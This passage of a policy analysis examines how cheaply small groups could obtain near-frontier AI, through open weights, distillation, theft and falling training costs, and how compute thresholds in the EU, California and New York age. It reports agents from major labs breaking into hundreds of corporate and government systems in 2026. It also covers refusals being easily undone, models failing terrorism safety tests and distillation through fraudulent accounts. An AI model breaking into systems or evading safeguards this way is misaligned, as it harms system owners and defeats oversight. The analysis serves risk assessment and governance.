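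Models small enough to run at home, on a single consumer graphics card, are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that they matched the performance of frontier models within a year. It has listed no newer measurement, so this lag is the least certain in the table.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
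| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general index | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general index | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models on one consumer graphics card | A year or less |

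### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In the strict form of distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces this sum over all tokens:

−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Outsiders can rarely see a closed model's full probabilities, so they usually use the text it generates. They send the teacher many questions, keep the good answers and train the student to predict them token by token. This is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the long trial and error that produced the ability, and the student only has to imitate the results.

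In 2025 DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compared the models' scores in its April 2026 essay. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is the PhD-level science exam. Sizes are given as the number of parameters used for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
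| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student is about 21 times smaller than the largest, but it scores only ten points lower on MATH. Its AIME score is less than half the largest student's. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it does little better than guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

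The reductions in compute vary just as much. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by several times on GPQA, but by at least a hundred times on MATH. For broad ability, Epoch AI estimates on weaker evidence that the reduction is several times. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they are based on. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the mini models often do worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

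A small group could easily afford to distill a narrow skill from someone else's model. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. At $10 per million, the price Willison gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro's output, generating them with a teacher model would cost $40,000. Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on them would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than $2,000 of chip time. But Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the student. Cheap distillation therefore usually depends on having an open-weight model to start from as well as a teacher.

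Distillation has other limits. The seller of a closed model can restrict it to selected customers, and a student can't learn from answers that the teacher refuses to write. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at building attacks. Models also need their own practice to reason well across many kinds of tasks, so a group that wants a broadly capable model will probably still have to pay for reinforcement learning.

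Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation on a much larger scale, by training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Forkast reported that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable.

Developers such as OpenAI routinely distil their own models. The accusations concern customers who distil a rival's model, which Anthropic's terms forbid. Forkast reports that Anthropic's accusation involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distilling a closed model requires sending queries through the seller's computers, so the seller can look for unusual patterns and close accounts, though by then the customer may have enough answers. A group that runs an open-weight teacher on its own chips leaves no record with a seller.

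### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only way a group could get a model its developer has never released. If a frontier model's weights take up about as much space as Kimi K3's, they would fit on a portable drive. Getting them out of a well-guarded company is the hard part, and it takes skilled intruders or an insider. The thief must then run the model without the developer's own software. A state's intelligence service is better suited to this than a team of thirty engineers. As long as open models are only a few months behind, a thief who wants general ability gains little more than a few months' lead, which may not justify the risk.

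### What adaptation and data removal can change

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats, with web access, and for cybersecurity they used hacking exercises. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

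The study is reassuring about gpt-oss and shows that even expert fine-tuning may not make up for a weaker starting model. Its result can't be applied to much stronger models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer took a different precaution.

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking during post-training, though nobody had set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the ability to security material in its general data and its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed that material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. On a test of attacking recently disclosed flaws in real software, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the security material.

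The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, but it is still very capable at hacking. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, 85.7 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026).

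Removing data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because anyone who wanted to misuse the model would first have to teach it the missing skill. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo the refusals easily. Hacking skill is probably hard to remove this way, because finding flaws draws on the same knowledge as writing good code. Removal might work better for biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but Moonshot's experiment did not test that.

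### What cheap training adds

As long as strong open models keep appearing, cheap training adds little to the danger from small groups. A group that downloads a model is only months behind the frontier, whereas in most of the cases worked out above it would have to wait years to train its own, and Mistral's experience suggests that its own model might be worse. A group might still train from scratch to get a specialist model, as Mirendil did, or a skill that open developers had removed. Falling costs matter indirectly, because they help companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have far less compute than the leaders, train models worth publishing.

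The supply of open models depends on a few companies, which often change their policies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek published R1. Governments may also restrict releases.

If releases stopped, the models already published would still be available. A small group could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, train it further or use it as a teacher, but its lag behind the frontier would grow. To go much further, it would have to distil a closed model, steal one or train its own. Sellers can restrict access and companies can improve their security, so cheap training would become the main route. The old open models would still shorten the wait. If they reduced the compute needed fivefold, the basic wait for a group with $10 million would fall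 from 3.4 years to about 2.2.

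## Is a capability still dangerous once the largest developers have moved on?

By the time a small group can train or adapt a model as good as today's best, the largest developers will have better ones. How much harm the older model can still do depends on how long the developers' lead lasts and whether it protects anyone.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The usual starting point is a model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025. It treats training as two conversions. Hardware turns a budget into a number of operations, and methods turn those operations into performance:

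performance = M(H(budget))

H rises every year as chips get cheaper, and M rises as methods improve. Together they produce an access effect, where a given level of performance needs a smaller budget each year, and a performance effect, where any given budget buys better performance each year. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe previously described both effects for data.

Suppose a large developer spends $1 billion on each training run, a small group spends $10 million, and costs fall 3.9-fold a year, as in the earlier basic case. The table shows what each run would have cost in year 0.

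| Year | Large developer, $1 billion a run | Small group, $10 million a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 | $3.9 billion | $39 million |
| 2 | $15 billion | $152 million |
| 3 | $59 billion | $593 million |
| 4 | $231 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 5 | $902 billion | $9 billion |

Suppose a dangerous ability would cost $3 billion to train in year 0, when neither the large developer nor the small group can afford it. The large developer reaches it before the end of the first year, and the small group reaches it about 3.4 years later, early in the fifth year. By then, the large developer is doing training runs that would have cost $300 billion in year 0. These are still a hundred times the size of the small group's, so the large developer has probably found other abilities that the small group won't have for years.

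If budgets stay constant, the delay of 3.4 years is the same for every ability, but large developers have been raising theirs. If the large developer's spending on each run grew 3.5-fold a year, as it has recently, and the small group's stayed at $10 million, each year of growth would add about 11 months to the delay. Old abilities would still spread to small groups, but each would take longer than the one before. For example, an ability that the large developer reached two years from now would take the small group another 5.2 years.

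Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, because most such capabilities should appear in general models that take a great deal of compute. They allow for exceptions. A specialised biology model could become dangerous on a modest budget, since the protein predictor AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3. A large developer can also fail to notice what its own model can do, in which case anyone might discover the capability after release.

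### Does the lead last?

An improvement that everyone can use doesn't close a gap in compute. Ho pointed out in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI that if a new method makes every training run three times as efficient, a developer with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times as much. A developer with less compute catches up only through something that helps it more than it helps the leader. Distillation does, though probably not by a factor of ten. Inventing better methods is a less promising way to catch up, since modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

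Because of the performance effect, better methods make a very large training run a more attractive investment, though they could in principle lead the largest developers to spend less. Many commentators expected spending to fall when DeepSeek released R1, while another Epoch AI essay argued the opposite. Spending on AI compute had already risen more than a thousandfold during years of rapid efficiency gains.

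Ordinary computers followed that pattern only for a while. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing to about 1 per cent of GDP by 2000, but that share then fell, possibly because most people who wanted a computer had one. The spending figures for 2026 show no sign that AI has reached a similar point, but if nearly everyone were already using a model that was good enough, further efficiency gains would mostly save money and the leaders' advantage would shrink.

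AI's contribution to research could widen the gap even if spending stopped growing, because the largest developers can use their best models, including unreleased ones, to develop the next generation. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research. Ho, writing for Epoch AI a month earlier, thought the gains so far were noticeable at most but would probably become important within a few years. Small groups also use AI agents for research, as Mirendil did, but they can only use models that somebody has released to them.

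The best-known case against a lasting lead comes from MIT. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run with a rich one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Cheaper hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better methods make that compute go 2.8 times as far. Loss follows a published formula in which C is effective compute:

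loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

With these numbers, the difference in loss between the two models grows for a little over three years, peaks at about 0.20 and then shrinks. After ten years it is below 0.09, even though the rich developer is then spending some $340 million a run, over 300,000 times as much as the meek one. No model can get below a loss of 1.7, so a developer close to that limit gains very little from more compute, while the meek developer still has room to improve. The timing is uncertain. With an older estimate of how quickly loss falls, the peak comes at about ten years instead of three.

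The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at a fixed low price had come remarkably close to the best models overall. When they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Their reasoning assumes that every model learns to predict the same body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. A model that practises tasks and learns from its own attempts has no such obvious limit, and recent models owe much of their ability to that kind of training.

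### Why the two sides disagree

Ho and the MIT group agree that the rich developer stays far ahead in compute, and in *Meek Models* the ratio keeps growing. They disagree about how much the extra compute adds to ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, shows that the answer depends on how one measures ability.

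By their calculation, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute. If one developer has a hundred times its rival's compute, its model therefore makes about half as many errors, however good the two models are. In a many-step task that a single error spoils, if the chance of an error at each step is e, the longest task a model completes half the time is about 0.69/e steps. The numbers below are invented to fit these rules.

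| | Large developer | Small group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step, early on | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Longest task, early on | 14 steps | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Errors per step, later | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.05 points |
| Longest task, later | 1,386 steps | 693 steps | 693 steps |

People who check the work after every step will eventually see no difference between the two models, but the difference will grow for those who want to hand over a whole project.

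Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version. Let P(C) be performance at compute C, and let the compute of two developers grow by factors of b and a each year, with b larger than a. They call a measure "meek" if the gap

P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC)

shrinks to zero as the years t go by. Every measure with a ceiling is meek, including any test scored out of 100. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. Task length grows much faster than that, so the leader keeps its advantage. Even on meek measures the gap widens before it closes, and it may take a long time to close.

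Ho's view seems more reliable for most commercial purposes over the next few years, because customers keep paying more for models that can do longer and harder work. But the dispute matters less for public safety. In both accounts, a group on a fixed budget eventually reaches any given level of ability, as long as training keeps getting cheaper. If that level is enough to do the harm, the group can do it however far ahead other developers are. The size of the lead does matter when the attacker has to beat a defender who also uses AI.

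### Harms that depend on who is ahead

In many cyberattacks, an attacker races to find a flaw before a defender finds and repairs it. A defender with a better model can search the same software earlier and more thoroughly. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could offer such tools to everyone, and that these developers would keep some advantage even if their models stopped improving, because they have the chips to run many more copies. In such races, an old hacking model loses much of its value once defenders have run a newer one over the same code.

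However, this protection only works once users have installed the fixes. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, defenders found the flaws first, but an open model could use their published fixes to locate the flaws and build attacks before users had received the updates. An organisation that rarely updates its software therefore benefits little when defenders find flaws first.

Developers with the best general models may also not lead in the skills that defence requires. Fogelson and colleagues note that attack and defence need not improve together, so one model may be slightly better at finding flaws while another is better at writing repairs or spotting intruders. Some aspects of an attack have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets, the speed, and the ability to adapt to an active defender. In these respects, a small group's lack of chips holds it back even if its model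 is good enough.

Attacks on people differ from attacks on software because people do not become harder to fool as software defences improve. A bank can improve its fraud detection every year, but its customers are no better than before at recognising a cloned voice on the phone. If the call gets past the bank's systems, the fraudster needs only a model that can fool a person.

### Harms that depend on passing a fixed level

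Chess is a harmless example of a capability with a fixed threshold, in this case beating a world champion. The best chess programs still improve with more compute, but Fogelson and colleagues observe that any cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion. A stronger program elsewhere doesn't help a person playing against that phone.

Help with making a pathogen probably works in much the same way. If a model can guide a novice through the crucial steps, the novice still has that help after someone else builds a better model. The better model might speed up the search for a treatment, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor would easily find a cure for an agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They say that making technologies that favour the attacker this strongly widely available may be an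 unacceptable risk, even if the leading developers stay well ahead.

Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level lies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, reports that some leading systems without bioweapons safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology benchmarks. If those benchmarks measured what an attacker needs, leading developers would have passed the dangerous level by early 2025, and cheaper models would now be close to it or past it. But answering virology questions differs from doing the laboratory work, and a specially fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" level in biology. These two findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and tests, but they leave a wide range for where the dangerous level could be.

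Part of the danger from automated AI research also depends on reaching a fixed level of capability, regardless of what larger developers have. If a model can do most of an AI researcher's work, any group that has it can improve its own models without hiring many people and without outside review of the results. A large developer with the same model and a hundred times the chips would run a hundred times as many experiments and reach each new result much sooner, but the small group could still get there later. How dangerous this is depends on what automated research makes possible and how fast it would run on a thousand rented chips.

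A ceiling on ability would erase the large companies' lead. *Meek Models* rightly presents this convergence as good news for access, but defenders would lose their advantage at the same time. Pilz and colleagues point out that safety would then depend on whether attack or defence is inherently easier in each field. Gundlach and colleagues describe the years before convergence as a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can study powerful models and design safety procedures before everyone has them.

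### What small groups need for the harms seen so far

Several kinds of harm already take very little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined the scores of more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35 per cent on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. The study also estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images.

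Each estimate started from a real case, such as the automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum or an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri listed the texts, images and sound clips that an AI model would have to produce, and measured the work of generating each on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. The number and length of the messages were uncertain, so Puri repeated the calculation over a range of assumptions. A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could generate the content for most of the campaigns. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were more than enough for every campaign, even at the upper estimates.

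The main assumption, which Puri accepts is not fully proven, is that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job. Puri cites one study in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, and others in which people recognised faked images or voices only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give around 50. Puri's study does not estimate how much damage such campaigns would do, and a campaign could produce a million posts without convincing anyone. The study also concerns the cost of running models, so these harms would be within reach of small groups even if training never got any cheaper.

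Armed groups are already using AI. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses it in both combat and day-to-day operations. Ordinary products are enough for this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that extremists will rely on commercial and open tools instead of building frontier systems, that they will use them most for propaganda and recruitment, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Safeguards on existing products are not much of an obstacle. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five of the models tested by Tech Against Terrorism failed its safety test.

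Developers' own tests concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers should treat conventional attacks as similarly important and hire experts in terrorism. That seems sensible, because planning a conventional attack probably takes less ability than making a pathogen, and a model several years behind the frontier may already help somewhat with the planning.

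### Will the first major attack come from a small group's own model?

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, is the most direct attempt to say how a large AI-enabled attack might come about. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work back to the decisions that allowed it. The paper examines mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, and ends with nine predictions that later events could prove false. It also notes that the dedicated risk teams at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

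Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained the thinking in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. He expects a major event to involve either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. A major event here means a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, thresholds similar to those in some frontier AI laws.

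Neither possibility requires the attackers to train anything themselves. Casper's expectation is reasonable as long as strong open models keep appearing, but an attack using a model that a small group had secretly trained from scratch would be evidence against it.

Sceptics accept that terrorists will use AI but doubt that it will transform what they can do. An attacker still needs materials, practical skill, and an organisation that can keep a plan secret for months. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) said that the global jihadi movement is too fractured to launch attacks as sophisticated as those of September 2001, though they thought advanced technology now posed equally serious terrorist threats. Broekaret and Clarke, who study how terrorists use AI, acknowledge that it makes planning easier for decentralised groups such as al-Qaeda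 and the Islamic State, but they think predictions of "pandemonium" will look mistaken in hindsight.

Both sides can cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a similar group could do far more damage with AI's help. But the cult's attempts at biological weapons failed even though it had money and trained scientists. A good model could have made those attempts far deadlier if the cult lacked knowledge, but advice would have been of limited help if the problem was contaminated cultures or poor equipment.

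The sceptics' reply is most convincing for biology and chemistry, where an attacker has to obtain and handle physical materials. It is much less convincing for cyberattacks, because they need no such materials and an agent can do the skilled work itself. AI may also reduce the need for an organisation, if agents can help a lone attacker as much as they helped Mirendil's lone researcher. Most attackers surely lack the means, but we can infer little from that about the rare group that already has materials and discipline and lacks only expertise.

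### Accidents at less careful developers

Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, so doubts about attackers' abilities don't make them less likely. A startup or a university laboratory may mean well but have nobody assigned to test how its model behaves when it works unsupervised.

Even developers with large safety teams have failed to control their agents. Pazzanese reports that in 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, among others, and METR has investigated how the agents behaved and worked together in that incident. A small team would usually run fewer agents, but it would also have fewer people watching them.

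The number of developers matters as well as the care each one takes. If each has a chance p of a serious accident in a year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one among n developers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer has a 1 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 5 per cent with five developers and 99 per cent with 500. Real accidents would not be fully independent, because many developers copy the same methods or start from the same open model. This makes the total harder to predict, and one cause could lead to several accidents.

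Developers also differ in how careful they are, and one with a 20 per cent chance of an accident adds more risk than fifteen with a 1 per cent chance each. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is that careless. A regulator that persuades nineteen out of twenty developers to behave well may therefore remove much less than 95 per cent of the risk.

Whether the least careful developer determines the outcome depends on how accidents spread. Fogelson and colleagues describe two views. In the pessimistic view, a single badly behaved system at the frontier is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the risk depends on the worst system. In the more optimistic view, many well-behaved systems can contain a bad one, so the average system matters more, and having many developers may even make the world safer.

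The leaders' head start supports the optimistic view for some accidents. Larger developers have already seen the abilities of a follower's model, and perhaps its failures, and the follower can adopt any remedies they have published. If one of the follower's agents escapes and starts breaking into computers, defenders will have better models to stop it with. But some mistakes are permanent. If a small developer publishes a model without noticing that it can help a novice make a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies, however advanced the best models have become.

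## What happens to laws that apply above a set amount of training compute?

The European Union and California now require the largest AI developers to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Most of these duties apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute set in the law. A small developer may therefore have no legal duty to check a model before publishing it, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

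### What the threshold is for

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because it has to book the chips. Nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do until training is well under way, and finding out takes experts and time. A compute threshold is an easy first filter for picking out a few models for closer attention. It also spares small developers. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

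The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold has little scientific basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research shows models above it to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Its supporters meant it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023, when no model had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025.

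### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above this threshold to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The legal test is capability, and compute only determines who must make the case. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes.

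The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Other parts of the Act do not apply until 2028.

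California's SB 53 sets two tiers of duties for AI developers. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Only large frontier developers can be fined under the Act, even though smaller ones must also meet the basic duties.

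Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped independent audits, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes every year, beginning by 1 January 2027.

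New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds a requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that oversees them. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

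| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ FLOP, open to challenge | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Test for the heaviest duties | Systemic risk | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Serious incidents reportable | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
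| Largest fine | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Position in December 2026 | Commission can enforce rules on general-purpose models | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it as the third state to legislate. Congress could override all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years.

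Regulators mostly have to trust developers' compute figures. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California more broadly because enforcement there depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Governor Gavin Newsom responded to such concerns in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

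### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose an ability takes C FLOP to train today, and the law applies above a line L. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a developer can reach the ability without crossing the line after

T = ln(C/L) ÷ ln(g)

years. An ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need 10²⁵ after 2.1 years if g is 3, and after one year if g is 10. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. At a g of 3, another developer could match it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP from about the end of 2026, just as New York's law takes effect. At a g of 10, that became possible in the spring of 2026.

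Small groups already fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At October's rental price and the utilisation assumed earlier, a training run of that size costs about $217 million, more than twice the largest budget of a small group as defined here. Reaching the EU's threshold costs about $22 million, so it would apply to a well-funded small group but not to one with $10 million. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

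California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as training budgets grow. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of the later ones will be far behind the frontier at the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a regulator with few technical staff would spend its time on them instead of on the models that matter. California's revenue test limits the problem, since the heavy duties would still apply only to large companies. The EU has no such test, and one proposal that Ansari cites would raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, with periodic reviews.

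Correcting the two faults would mean moving the threshold in opposite directions. The table starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and shows how far the threshold would have to fall to stay at a fixed level of ability, with g at 3, and how far it would have to rise to keep up with the largest training runs, which have been growing fivefold a year.

| Year | Line at a fixed ability | Cost of a run at that line, at October's rent | Line that follows the frontier |
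|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | $217 million | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $72 million | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $24 million | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |

After three years, the two lines differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so no single threshold can both give early warning of new abilities and guard against the spread of old ones. Early warning requires a threshold that follows the rising line, while guarding against the spread of an old ability requires one that follows the falling line. Current laws were mostly written for early warning.

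### Gaps that have nothing to do with training efficiency

Even if training never became cheaper, a threshold would miss some dangerous systems.

Developers can get better results from a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and this extra computing does not count as training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), a team from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call the improvement an inference gain in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. In one of their examples, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI reasoning model, by using a technique that generates many lines of reasoning and repeatedly combines them.

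The same paper describes systems gains, which come from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown flaw in real software. Such software can be expensive to design, but anyone can copy the design once it is public. Asset gains come from giving the model something its developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens. Few small groups have such assets, so asset gains matter more for governments.

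Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that tools and extra thinking time achieve little with a weak model, and they accept that most of the striking examples used models at or near the frontier. But an open-weight model is often close enough to the frontier, and a group that downloads one can add the tools without doing any training.

Post-training is a smaller gap in these laws than it used to be, because California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Deciding what else to include is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should cover the compute used to generate synthetic data, or a training run that fails and restarts from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of its use might count as training. A developer close to the threshold has an incentive to choose the answers that keep it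 below.

Whether SB 53 applies also depends on who did the training. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. On a plain reading, a group that downloads a model above that threshold and fine-tunes it with little compute is not a frontier developer, because another company used nearly all the compute. The definition also covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data, so it excludes specialised biology models of any size.

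New York's law originally covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 amendments removed this provision. It would have covered a serious attempt to copy a whole frontier model, but not the narrow distillation described earlier, which cost about $40,000.

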